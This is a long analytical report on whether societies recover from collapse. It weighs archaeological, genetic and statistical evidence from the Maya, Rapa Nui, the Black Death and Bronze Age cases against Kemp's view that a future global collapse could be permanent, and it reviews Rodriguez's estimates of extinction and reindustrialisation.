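Archaeologists disagree about the Maya collapse partly because they dig in different places. Elizabeth Graham works at Lamanai and Tipu in Belize, where she sees no crisis at the end of the Classic period. The skeletons show no increase in poor diet, the population seems constant, and people maintained their terraces and kept making sophisticated pottery. Stephen Houston digs inland in northern Guatemala, where he says "there absolutely is a collapse". He thinks the cities lost their elite and became unattractive, and that people "voted with their feet" rather than dying in the streets. If he is right, the collapse was final for many cities but not for the Maya people, several million of whom speak Mayan languages today.

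The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC is the hardest of the four cases for the gradual view. Fire destroyed palaces in Greece, the Hittite empire in Anatolia broke up, and nobody rebuilt the burnt Syrian port of Ugarit as a city. According to Middleton, the historian Robert Drews judged this "arguably the worst disaster in ancient history". Other scholars think that the end of the palaces left a more equal and less burdensome society. Haldon and colleagues rightly point out that the pace of change varied between regions and that some states survived, but each of the places that burned could still have collapsed sharply. The Greeks who later built city-states recovered writing, long-distance trade and large settlements, but never restored the palace system.

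### Rapa Nui and its missing catastrophe

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, became the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In the version that Diamond's book made famous, the islanders cut down their forest to support a growing population, then fell into famine, war and cannibalism in the 1600s, before any European had seen the island. Supporters of this theory put the earlier population at about 15,000. Visitors in the 1700s estimated 1,500 to 3,000, which would mean that 80% to 90% of the people had disappeared. But the visitors' estimates would also fit a population that had grown slowly since the first settlers arrived in about 1250 and had never been large.

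Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested the two possibilities with DNA from fifteen islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. Most of them lived after Europeans first arrived in 1722, but probably before the disasters of the 1860s. If most of the population had died in the 1600s, later islanders would all descend from a small group of survivors, and their genomes would show it. The team estimated how the effective population size had changed across a hundred generations. Effective population size is the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic patterns, and it cannot be read directly as a headcount. The estimate was lowest about 800 years before the fifteen were born, which the team connects with the settlement of the island, and then rose steadily.

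Since different histories can produce similar curves, the team also simulated populations that went through a second crash of varying severity. The best match had no second crash, and crashes that left only 10% to 50% of the population did not fit. A separate measure, the length of the DNA stretches inherited in identical form from both parents, ruled out only crashes that left a fifth or less. A smaller loss, such as a quarter of the islanders in the 1600s, therefore remains possible. The genomes also have no bearing on the deforestation, for which there is good evidence.

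Rapa Nui did suffer a sharp collapse, but two centuries later than in the old story. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the population. Smallpox followed, and only about 110 people remained, less than a tenth of even the lowest eighteenth-century estimate. Anyone who cites the new research as evidence that collapses are usually gradual should also count this sudden one.

### A sharp loss that most societies survived

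A society can survive losing many people quickly. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a third and a half of its people within about five years, but the historian John Hatcher told Science that it did not overturn the existing social order. Kings continued to collect taxes, the Church continued to appoint priests, and England and France continued their war.

The population recovered much more slowly than the institutions. England probably did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century, partly because plague kept returning. In this report's terms, the Black Death was a sharp loss of people that took centuries to reverse, with little lasting loss of the capacity to govern or meet basic needs.

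The Black Death is a better test of recovery without outside help than Hiroshima, because it struck almost all of Europe and the Middle East in the same few years and few regions had people to spare. It was an easy test in another respect, because plague leaves fields, mills, ships and books intact. The survivors had more land and tools per person than before. Survivors of a disaster that ruined harvests or destroyed equipment would not have this advantage.

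The aftermath depended on politics. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises a comparison between England and Egypt. In England, the crisis led to some redistribution of wealth and better rights for workers. In Egypt, the elite responded mainly with repression and shared nothing. The same disease could therefore leave one surviving society better placed to develop than another.

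### Counting endings and recoveries

Famous cases are poor evidence of what usually happens, because people choose them for being dramatic. Several groups have tried to use larger samples instead.

*The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), uses a method from research on human ageing. It calculates what proportion of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. The sample contained 324 premodern states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, but the risk of a state ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. A second database showed the same pattern, according to an account on the website Resilience.

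Scheffer and colleagues conclude that the causes historians usually name, such as conquest, coups and drought, are only half of the explanation, because something also weakens states over roughly two hundred years. We would expect this if the conditions that support a society decline slowly until an ordinary shock can bring it down. The plateau is harder to interpret. Old states might stop getting weaker, or the fragile ones might have ended by then, leaving sturdier states that are still weakening.

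However, the end of a state need not be a collapse. The study drew on Luke Kemp's database of state lifespans, which dates an ending by significant changes in a state's form, function or sovereignty, as Kemp explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. A conquest that replaced the ruler but left every village unchanged could therefore count. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosted the project, planned to classify each ending as a collapse, a transformation, a conquest or a change of dynasty. This distinction matters because in a computer simulation of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), 30% of states broke down from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The lifespans show that states are temporary, but they don't record what happened to the people in them.

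*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) combines studies from 16 regions, covering 30,000 years, that use radiocarbon dates as a rough measure of population. More people leave more rubbish, hearths and bones, so more dated finds from a century suggest that more people lived then. The paper identifies 154 downturns, which are periods when the number of dates falls significantly below the expected trend. Their median length was 98 years. Forty-seven lasted fifty years or less, and 29 lasted more than five hundred. About a third of the downturns involved a drop of more than half.

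To measure recovery, let $D$ be the depth of the drop and $R$ the part of it that remains when the downturn ends. For a population that ends below its starting level, the resilience score of Riris and colleagues then simplifies to

$$\frac{D - R}{D + R}.$$

The score is 1 after a full recovery and 0 if the population has regained nothing. The median was 0.64, or $R \approx 0.22D$, which means a typical population had regained a little under four fifths of its loss. But 86% of downturns ended with the population still below its starting level, partly because a downturn counts as over once the curve is no longer significantly below the trend, which can happen before a full recovery, and partly because the next downturn often began before recovery was complete. Both figures support the modest claim that populations usually regained most of what they had lost, over several generations.

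Regions with more frequent downturns also lost less in each one and recovered better. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated setbacks taught people how to cope, and that farming and herding societies had more setbacks and more practice. The pattern could also arise if having more dated finds makes small dips visible, since a region's downturns would then look more frequent and milder.

The most recent of these projects, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), describes 168 political crises, from prehistory to the industrial age, recorded in a database called CrisisDB. The team coded each crisis for consequences such as warfare, epidemics and constitutional reform, found that these were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. FJehn, who worked from the 2024 preprint, gives a median length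 of 22 years and a range from under one year to more than two hundred. About half of the crises led to some kind of civil war, and only about 5% to some kind of collapse.

About eight of the 168 cases, or five per cent, ended in collapse. This is encouraging evidence that societies in trouble often avoid collapse, and Hoyer (2025) describes some that did so through reform while violence was already growing, including early Republican Rome and mid-nineteenth-century England. But the figure does not measure how often societies recover after collapsing. Estimating that would require following the eight or so that collapsed, and eight are too few to support a general rate.

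### What slow change can hide

Critics of the gradual view can accept that people survived. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins objects to the word "transformation" for the end of Roman rule in the west because it suggests that Rome quietly turned into something different and no worse. Middleton, who reports this objection, agrees that a neutral word can hide the horrors people lived through. He also points to historians who think living standards fell after Rome but consider the period no less worthy of study.

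Some of these losses lasted for centuries. Clerks in the Greek palaces kept accounts in a script now called Linear B. When the palaces burned, the script went out of use, and nobody in Greece is known to have written again until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet about four hundred years later. In north-east England, some villages held on to Roman ways while their neighbours quickly gave up Latin, Roman-style kitchenware and Roman building methods. In what is now the south-western United States, the population shrank by as much as 75% between 1250 and 1450. The Hohokam, who had built a vast system of irrigation canals around present-day Phoenix, disappeared from the area. The archaeologist Randall McGuire calls this "a slow process over 150 years or more" and asks whether they even knew it was a collapse.

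McGuire may be right about the speed of the collapse, but the canals still went out of use. The evidence that famous collapses were gradual is considerably stronger than the evidence that societies recovered what they lost. If a population and its language survive, there are people who could rebuild, but they may not regain a particular skill or institution.

Paul Fish, another archaeologist of the Hohokam, doubts that the dating evidence is good enough to show how fast their decline was. Errors in radiocarbon dates can make a sudden event look gradual. Suppose that half of a population died in a single year, and that each dated find had a random error with a standard deviation of 50 years. A curve summing all the dates would take about 130 years to go from 10% to 90% of the drop. That is longer than the median downturn that Riris and colleagues found, so a decline that appears to have lasted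 a century could have been a disaster that lasted a few years.

Blurred dates can also weaken the critics' case. If a population fell sharply and recovered within twenty years, the dip might not appear on such a curve, so the method probably misses the quickest recoveries. Imprecise dates also make it easy to match a social change to a drought that happened at about the same time. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, used layers of volcanic ash with known dates to get a more precise record of a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People had continued to live there through the climate swings of the past thousand years, although a bad climate should have emptied such a marginal place first. Blurred dates also cannot explain why the end of Roman rule in the west looks slow, because historians have written sources for it.

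### The collapses that nobody could study

A more basic objection is that the historical record cannot include a collapse that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Suppose that a worldwide collapse had an even chance of causing extinction, and that four imaginary worlds each faced two such collapses. On average, only one of the four would still have historians. They would find two collapses and two recoveries, and might conclude that humanity always recovers. They would find the same record if the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, so they could not tell from the record alone which risk they had faced.

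This selection effect is strongest for human extinction and much weaker for local collapses. Outsiders can study a society that vanished completely, as archaeologists have done in Norse Greenland, so the evidence does include final local losses. A small group that left few durable remains might still escape notice. Other biases have the opposite effect. Riris and colleagues left out regions with no reported downturn, which makes past populations look less stable than they were, and writers on collapse prefer spectacular ruins to towns where little happened.

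The selection effect removes one reason for confidence, that humanity has always survived before, but it isn't evidence that a worldwide collapse would be final. We can still learn from local collapses how survivors behave, what they preserve, and how long they take to rebuild. But nearly all of those survivors could move elsewhere or trade with outsiders. The inland Maya could walk to towns that still functioned, and the Greeks could borrow an alphabet from people who had never stopped writing.

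## The view that the next collapse would be global and permanent

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on threats to humanity, compiled the database of state lifespans that Scheffer's team used. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) largely agrees with the archaeologists who see past collapses as regional and survivable, and adds that many ordinary people gained when their rulers fell. But he expects future collapses to be far grimmer. He thinks people in the past lived through collapses because they could walk away from them, and that hardly anyone could do so now.

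Summaries of Kemp's view differ on how much worse the next collapse would be. On its page for *Goliath's Curse*, his British publisher, Penguin, warns of a collapse that "will likely be global, swift and irreversible". His American publisher, Penguin Random House, describes one "likely to be long-lasting and more dire than ever before". A collapse followed by recovery three centuries later would fit the second description but not the first. In a 2019 Aeon essay that summarises his reasons, Kemp wrote only that it was "not clear that we could pick up the pieces". The claim that the next collapse would be global and irreversible needs a much stronger argument, because it implies that the collapse would probably be an existential catastrophe.

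### Goliaths and the people who left them

Kemp dislikes the word "civilisation" because it flatters societies that relied on slavery and war. He calls them Goliaths, meaning collections of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he lists three conditions that let them form. There must be a resource that rulers can easily see, steal and store, such as grain. A small group must be able to monopolise the best weapons. The land must also be "caged", meaning that it is hard for people to leave. Papua New Guinea had farming about as early as Egypt, but its bananas, yams and taro did not keep for long, and no state formed there.

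Goliaths then undermine themselves. Wealth buys political influence, which brings more wealth, so elites take a growing share until the society is too weak to withstand a shock. Kemp's opening example is Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi in the eleventh century, where a priestly class practised human sacrifice at elite funerals. Within fifty years of the first signs of instability, half the population had gone. Just over a century later, the surrounding region was empty. Nobody rebuilt the city, but the collapse was not final for the people who left, and much of Cahokia's culture lived on in other communities for centuries.

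### Were people better off afterwards?

Kemp's modern example of a beneficial collapse is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, he reports, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most indicators had improved even relative to neighbouring countries, although school enrolment and adult literacy had declined. But comparing two dates leaves out events between them, including the famine of 1991–92, which killed more than 200,000 people. Somalia also had functioning neighbours, foreign trade and money from relatives abroad.

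For ancient societies, the main evidence comes from skeletons. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, so bones from dated graves give a rough record of living conditions. The bookseller's summary in Past Forward's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) includes the best-known result, that people were taller and healthier after the fall of Rome than under the empire. Kemp's account of states as predators suggests that this was because rulers were taking less of the harvest.

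Other explanations also fit the skeletal evidence. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) also found that physical health worsened as the Roman population grew and improved as it shrank. But the evidence suggested that diets improved while health worsened, and the paper attributes the poor health to diseases that spread through dense settlement and long-distance trade. Burial customs may distort the record as well, because rich Romans often cremated their dead while later Christians buried theirs, which would leave the poor overrepresented among Roman skeletons. The paper considers and rejects this explanation, but the historian Bret Devereaux, writing in 2022, before Kemp's book appeared, thought it could still undermine the whole comparison. He judged that most of the archaeological evidence contradicts the idea that ordinary people gained from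 the end of Roman rule.

Post-collapse skeletons come only from survivors and their descendants. The survivors may have had more land each, as survivors of the Black Death did, so their children could have grown taller even if the collapse had killed a third of the population.

Whatever caused the improvement, we shouldn't expect it to happen again. Sewers, vaccines and antibiotics now let people live in crowded cities without the diseases that stunted the Romans. Kemp, who admires the life of ice-age foragers, estimates that a quarter of their children died before age one and that only half reached puberty. Today fewer than one child in twenty dies before age five. So we can accept that a modern collapse would be worse without believing that past ones were a relief.

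### Four reasons why the next one would differ

**People have nowhere else to go.** States now control almost all habitable land, and since 2007–08 more than half of humanity has lived in cities. Kemp is right that this makes it hard to leave a state while it exists. But borders would matter much less if the states guarding them had collapsed, so they can't explain why survivors would fail to recover. Population size is a better explanation. Kemp puts the combined late ice-age population of Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia at about half a million. Eight billion people could not go back to foraging, even though today's warmer climate would support more foragers than the ice-age climate did. They could go back to simpler farming, as many people did after earlier collapses, if they had land, seed and someone to teach them.

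Modern societies depend on specialised production. An average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, counting heating, electricity and construction, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. Much of this energy reaches people through systems that few of them could repair. In Aeon, Kemp cites the New York blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, and says most New Yorkers would not have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. He adds that people in industrial societies lack basic survival skills and that groups and institutions, rather than individuals, now hold most technical knowledge.

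The blackout is a weak example. New York also lost power in 1965 and 2003 without looting on that scale, and Kemp mentions the city's financial troubles as a cause. His book later rejects the idea that disasters produce mass panic, citing fifty years of research in which people mostly organised to help one another. The point about skills is stronger, but it applies unevenly. About a quarter of the world's workers are still in agriculture, and a family that grows most of its own food is much less exposed than one that buys everything, though it may still depend on bought seed and fertiliser.

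When a bank, port or power grid stops working, the failure can spread to other systems that rely on it. Kemp's historical precedent is the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, where trade made several kingdoms rich but also vulnerable to collapsing together.

**Weapons remain after the states that built them collapse.** When the Soviet Union broke up, it had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and officials elsewhere later had reason to fear that some of the material had reached the market. Nobody used the weapons, and by 1996 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had handed theirs over to Russia with American financial help. The episode supports Kemp's worry about what would happen if no functioning state were left to pay for such an operation.

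These four steps do not all support the same conclusion.

| Step | What it adds to speed | What it adds to permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere to go | Little | Survivors cannot join a working society or live by foraging |
| Specialised production | Shortages begin when stocks run out | Survivors must relearn lost skills |
| Spreading failures | The main source of speed and reach | No outside help while the failure is general |
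| Surviving weapons | A war could do its damage in hours | Only if the damage prevents rebuilding |

Collapse would be fast mostly because of the third step. The arguments for permanence are more scattered, and each depends on how completely people, skills and equipment disappear.

### From many states to one world

Kemp criticises earlier writers for relying on too few examples. Four of the five historical cases in Diamond's book were small, isolated communities. Kemp therefore examines dozens of collapses and uses his Mortality of States dataset, which he describes as covering over 300 states across 5,000 years. Penguin's New Zealand page for *Goliath's Curse* (2025) advertises more than 440 "societal lifespans", though the two figures may be counts of different units. In his introduction, Kemp explains why he wants a broad range of cases but gives no sampling rule, so the proportion of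 his cases that turned out well or badly is not an estimate of how collapses usually go.

The average state in the dataset lasted 326 years, while empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 on average. This pattern does not show that a worldwide system would be more fragile still. Kemp says that most states did not end in societal collapse. The pattern also describes single states, whereas the world system contains 205 by his count, and they can fail separately.

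Suppose these 205 states ended at random and independently, at the historical average rate. One would end roughly every nineteen months, and the chance of even twenty ending in the same year would be far below one in a billion. So the lifespans of individual states, however well we measure them, imply almost nothing about the risk of a worldwide collapse. That risk depends on whether one shock can hit most states at once or failures can spread from state to state.

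The late Bronze Age collapse is the closest thing to a historical test of this view, because the whole network fell within a century. But Egypt and the Phoenician ports survived, as did many societies outside the network. Historians know of no case in which every region failed, so both Kemp and his critics have to argue from the mechanisms of collapse.

### How connection produces speed

In *Synchronous failure* (2015), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe how a crisis could become global. Several stresses first combine to push one system, such as energy supply, into a different state. If other systems shift at about the same time, their troubles interact and the larger crisis spreads quickly around the world. They identify three underlying causes: the growing size of the human economy relative to natural resources, denser and faster connections, and increasing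 similarity between places. Similar places can fail together even if they aren't directly connected. For example, wheat, rice and maize provide about two thirds of the world's food energy, so a disease of one of them could cause shortages in countries that hardly trade with each other.

Their case studies were the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09. These crises were fast and reached most of the world, but world output was growing again by 2010.

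The mathematics of networks explains why connection can make a failure sudden. Kemp relies on a 2010 paper in *Nature*, by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, on networks that need each other. Imagine power stations and the communication hubs that control them. Each station has one partner hub, and either fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. Now destroy some stations at random, leaving a share $p$. Their hubs fail, which isolates other hubs, whose stations then fail too. If each node has $k$ random links on average, the share $x$ of each network that still works when this process ends satisfies

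$$x = p\,(1 - e^{-kx})^2.$$

For a single network, the bracket is not squared. With $k = 4$, a single network shrinks smoothly as the initial damage increases, and disappears only when fewer than 25% of its nodes survive that damage. The paired networks collapse abruptly. When slightly more than 61% of the stations survive, about 31% of each network still works. When slightly fewer survive, the whole system fails, although 54% of a single network would still work after the same damage.

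This supports Kemp's claim about speed, but it also suggests a remedy. If half of the station-hub pairs could work without each other, say because the stations had manual controls and the hubs had batteries, the same damage would leave about 52% of the stations working. The sudden collapse comes from strict dependence, where nothing can replace a missing partner, and real networks vary widely in how closely they fit this condition.

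Buldyrev and colleagues' model does not include repair, so it cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent. They had in mind the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which failures passed between the power grid and its communication network. Nearly the whole country lost electricity, but most of it had power again within a day. Engineers could restart the grid because the power stations were intact, the staff were alive and neighbouring countries still had electricity.

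### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim gives reasons to think people may not build more spare capacity, even if it makes systems safer. He builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed quite differently. Bostrom was mainly thinking of dangerous inventions, but Manheim argues that ordinary progress could have a similar result without one, because growing complexity makes systems fragile, and that this may be inevitable under certain conditions.

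A factory that keeps three months of spare parts pays for storage every year, while a competitor that keeps three days' worth can charge less and in most years suffers no penalty. If the parts stop arriving, the second factory closes, and so do its customers, who had no say in the decision. In 2011, floods in Thailand cut the supply of hard drives and halted production on several continents, because firms had each saved money in ways that left them all dependent on a few factories on one flood plain.

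The hypothesis is conditional, and its weakest assumption is that nobody corrects the problem in time. Firms do find new suppliers after a scare, and governments can require banks to hold reserves or utilities to keep spare equipment. But people learn from small shocks only about the weaknesses those shocks expose. A system could get steadily better at handling floods in one country and still be unable to cope if fifty countries lost electricity at once.

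Even if Manheim is right, his argument is mostly about how likely a collapse is and how far it would spread. The fragility that brings down a complex system need not stop people from building a simpler one.

### What connection gives back

Kemp's own book contains some of the best evidence that connection protects people. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and specialists in a recent survey of 216 mainly attributed their extinction to demographic factors. Kemp cites a calculation that, with so few people in each group, a 1.5% fall in the share of children who reached adulthood could have ended the species within 2,000 years. Our ancestors exchanged partners, tools and knowledge over long distances. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa still maintain gift-giving friendships with people up to 200 kilometres away, and can stay with them in a disaster.

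Modern trade also gives countries some protection against local disasters. A country with a failed harvest can buy grain from one with a good harvest, and hard drive manufacturers had largely recovered from the Thai floods within about a year. Kemp argues in Aeon that connection helps only up to a point. He says links between banks absorb losses at first, but spread them beyond a certain density. This is plausible, though it would be surprising if the whole world economy had a single such point. A friendship with someone 200 kilometres away adds a source of help without making daily life depend on it, whereas a supply chain with only one possible supplier adds a way to fail. A country can have many links of both kinds, so we can't tell which effect is larger by counting connections.

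Kemp has a good argument that recovery from a global collapse would be harder because there would be no outside help. In the linked fold equations from earlier, two collapsed societies recover only once conditions $a$ rise above about 0.444 in both, compared with 0.385 for one society on its own. Recovery is still possible above the higher threshold, so to show that a global collapse would be irreversible, Kemp would also have to show that conditions could never again become good enough.

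A failure could reach every country and still leave some with farms, ports and a working government. Those countries could later help others. A collapse that was equally deep everywhere would rule out that help.

Lost knowledge is probably Kemp's best reason for expecting a long collapse. The Greeks lost Linear B because only a few palace clerks used it. Modern technical knowledge exists in far more copies. If a thousand libraries held the same manual and each had an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance of losing every copy would be about one in 23,000. But the chances would not be independent if the manuals were all on servers that needed the same electricity supply. Even a surviving manual leaves out much of what an experienced worker knows about a task such as casting a turbine blade, and the people who can do it today rely on suppliers who have skills of their own.

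## Whether a collapsed industrial society would rebuild

Survivors of a global collapse could live for centuries without industrial skills, so showing that people would survive does not show that they would ever rebuild an industrial society. Rebuilding would take three stages: enough people must stay alive to raise another generation, their descendants must farm well enough to feed towns and governments, and at least one society must then industrialise again. If the first stage fails, humanity dies out. If only the last one fails, people remain farmers, which would still be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if it never ended.

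### Enough survivors

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| | Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, such as a pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "exceedingly unlikely" |
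| Case 2, such as a nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | "very unlikely" |
| Case 3, such as a nuclear and biological war | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | "fairly unlikely" |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She bases these judgements on reading, interviews and rough arithmetic. She reports spending one to ten hours on most of the topics and calls the study a first step.

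Rodriguez defines collapse as the loss, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power and transport, along with effective government. She doubts that Case 1 would cause a collapse. A reader replying to the study argues that it couldn't, because if half of humanity died and nothing else was damaged, there would be twice as much stored food per person, and the survivors could keep the better half of the farmland and oil wells running.

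Food would soon run short after a collapse. Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies could support billions of people for several months to a year. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she gave less than a week for all supplies and a week or two for grain, so these estimates are very rough. But her conclusion doesn't depend much on them, because between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If half of those people died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million would still be feeding themselves.

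Everyone else would have to learn survival skills. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died because they did not know how to hunt in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and found nearly all of it or a close substitute. The information therefore exists, but hungry people might not be able to apply it in time.

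She is optimistic only that humanity would avoid extinction. If civilisation did collapse in Case 1, her best guess is that violent competition for supplies would kill at least 97% of the 4 billion people who had survived the pandemic, leaving between 10 and 100 million. She expects the fighting to subside once there is enough food for those who remain, because attacking a neighbour would then be more dangerous than leaving them alone.

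Rodriguez estimates that a population could restart from as few as 100 to 1,000 people. She points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but the population still grew rapidly. If the 800,000 survivors of Case 3 lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have an area about the size of Oxfordshire. She still expects bands to find one another at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, unless fear of infection kept them apart for a generation.

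Her main quantitative argument is that many separate groups would all have to die out. If each of $n$ groups has an independent chance $q$ of dying out, the chance that all of them do is $q^n$. With 80 groups of 10,000 people and $q = 0.99$, this is 45%. With $q = 0.9$, the highest value she finds plausible, it is about 1 in 4,600.

The weak point is independence, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is also a chance $h$ of something that kills every group, such as a winter that outlasts everyone's stores. The chance of extinction is then

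$$h + (1-h)\,q^n.$$

If $h$ is 2%, no number of groups can bring the total below 2%. So once survivors are scattered, the argument depends almost entirely on $h$. She has good evidence that ordinary disasters do not reach everyone. Natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's people in 1931, their deadliest year of the past century. But a nuclear winter would affect every place, even though some would be colder than others.

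A second man-made catastrophe could also raise $h$, a possibility the study mostly leaves aside. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, Kemp says a combination of disasters is far more likely to end humanity than any single one. Even if Rodriguez is right that a collapse would rarely kill everyone directly, the survivors would remain exposed to later disasters.

### Farms, towns and a changed climate

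People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago. This suggests that inventing farming didn't require rare luck and that people would do it again if they had to. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors wouldn't have to, because they would inherit domesticated crops, books about how to grow them, and a vast supply of metal and tools to salvage. Thousands of years of breeding have made these crops far more productive than their wild ancestors.

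Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) describes practical steps for rebuilding after a pandemic. Farmers could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones, and rotate crops to restore the soil. With this knowledge and fairly simple tools, one farm worker could feed about five other people, who would be free to do other work.

The population could also recover, though perhaps more slowly than the optimists think. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says that a population growing at 2.2% a year, the fastest rate the world has ever seen, would increase tenfold in about a century, while one growing at the slower rate of a farming society would take about 240 years. The second figure implies growth of nearly 1% a year, but the world's population before 1700 grew by well under 0.1% a year on average. Even at 0.1%, a tenfold increase takes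 about 2,300 years. Her figure is possible, because settlers with plenty of empty land have managed 1% or more. But England also had plenty of land after the Black Death, and it took some three centuries to make up a much smaller loss.

Farming does not always lead to states, as Papua New Guinea shows. But the survivors would have wheat, rice and maize, and storable grain is one of Kemp's own conditions for a state to form. The most plausible serious obstacle at this stage is the climate.

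It is also the main reason Rodriguez (2022) warns readers against relying on her own earlier work in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* She wrote this second study in 2019 and 2020, drawing on research by Dartnell and by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, and published it as an unfinished draft. In her opening note, she rates the probability of stagnation "somewhat higher than I did when I was working on this piece". Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gives no new number there and does not withdraw her conclusion about direct extinction.

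### Industry has only begun once

Farming began many times, but industry began only in eighteenth-century Britain. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a response to a talk by Karim Jebari, suggests that British methods reached other countries within decades, before those countries could have industrialised on their own, so the single origin is weak evidence that industry would be unlikely to restart after a collapse. It concedes that this point only weakens an argument for pessimism and gives no positive reason to expect recovery.

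Historians disagree about how unusual Britain was when it industrialized. Some think Rome came close to an industrial revolution in the first century, or that China did under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines. Others think an industrial revolution needed cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention, all in one place.

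Rodriguez handles this uncertainty by treating industrialisation as a random event with the same chance every year. If the average wait after farming begins is $T$ years, the chance that industry appears within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/T}$. Her central guess for $T$ is 10,000 years and her pessimistic one is 90,000. The chance that industry appears within 10,000 years is 63% with the shorter wait and about 10% with the longer one. Industry actually appeared after roughly 10,000 years. That favours the shorter wait, but by less than four to one, so anyone who already had strong reasons to think that Britain got lucky could reasonably still think so.

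She then shortens the wait because survivors would have a head start. Her multipliers for the speed of recovery are:

- 0.5 to 1.5 for salvaged materials, after allowing for depleted resources
- 1.1 to 2 for surviving knowledge
- 1.1 to 3 for faster population growth
- 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values
- 0.9 to 1 for possible hostility to technology

Multiplying these factors gives a speedup of about 3 to 90 times, which shortens 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, and she calls her view of them "very speculative". Without that factor, the range is about 0.5 to 9, so at the low end reindustrialising could take nearly twice as long as it did the first time.

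Even with the pessimistic waiting times, she puts the probability that humanity would regain its technology at 97% to 99.9%. She compares those waits with the risk of natural extinction, which she takes to be 1 in 870,000 a year because the genus *Homo* has survived for so long. Over 33,000 years, her longest wait, this risk adds up to less than 4%. With a much looser limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, based on our own species alone, the probability of recovery falls to between 32% and 93%. Both estimates cover only the chance that survivors would have enough time to rebuild before an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. They are based on the assumption that industry would return eventually, which the pessimists doubt.

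### Starting again without easy coal

The first industrial revolution ran on coal that people could reach with picks, and much of that coal is gone. Roughly a trillion tonnes of proved reserves remain worldwide, and people use about nine billion tonnes a year. But "proved" means that a modern company could mine the coal at a profit with diesel excavators and powered pumps, and a farming society could reach much less of it.

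Rodriguez argues that there would be enough coal. In 2018, the largest coal mine in the world, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons from an open pit, double what all of Britain produced in 1850. This shows that large deposits still lie near the surface. But the mine's output depended on giant machines, so it is weaker evidence of how fast survivors could dig the coal out. British miners in 1850 worked mostly underground with hand tools and steam pumps, so survivors who recovered those techniques could mine underground as well as in open pits. The later the collapse, the harder the remaining coal would probably be to mine, because miners generally take the cheapest coal first.

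MacAskill thinks keeping coal in the ground is useful insurance for this reason, but doesn't think recovery depends on it. He roughly estimates a 95% chance of recovery with accessible coal and 90% without it. His estimate is not an independent check on Rodriguez's work, since he advised her project and used some of her research in his book.

Dartnell's main substitute for coal is wood. Charcoal burns hotter and cleaner than coal, and Brazilian ironworks still use it. People can also collect the vapours from heated wood to make solvents, pitch and fuel. In both world wars, Europeans ran cars on gas from wood burners.

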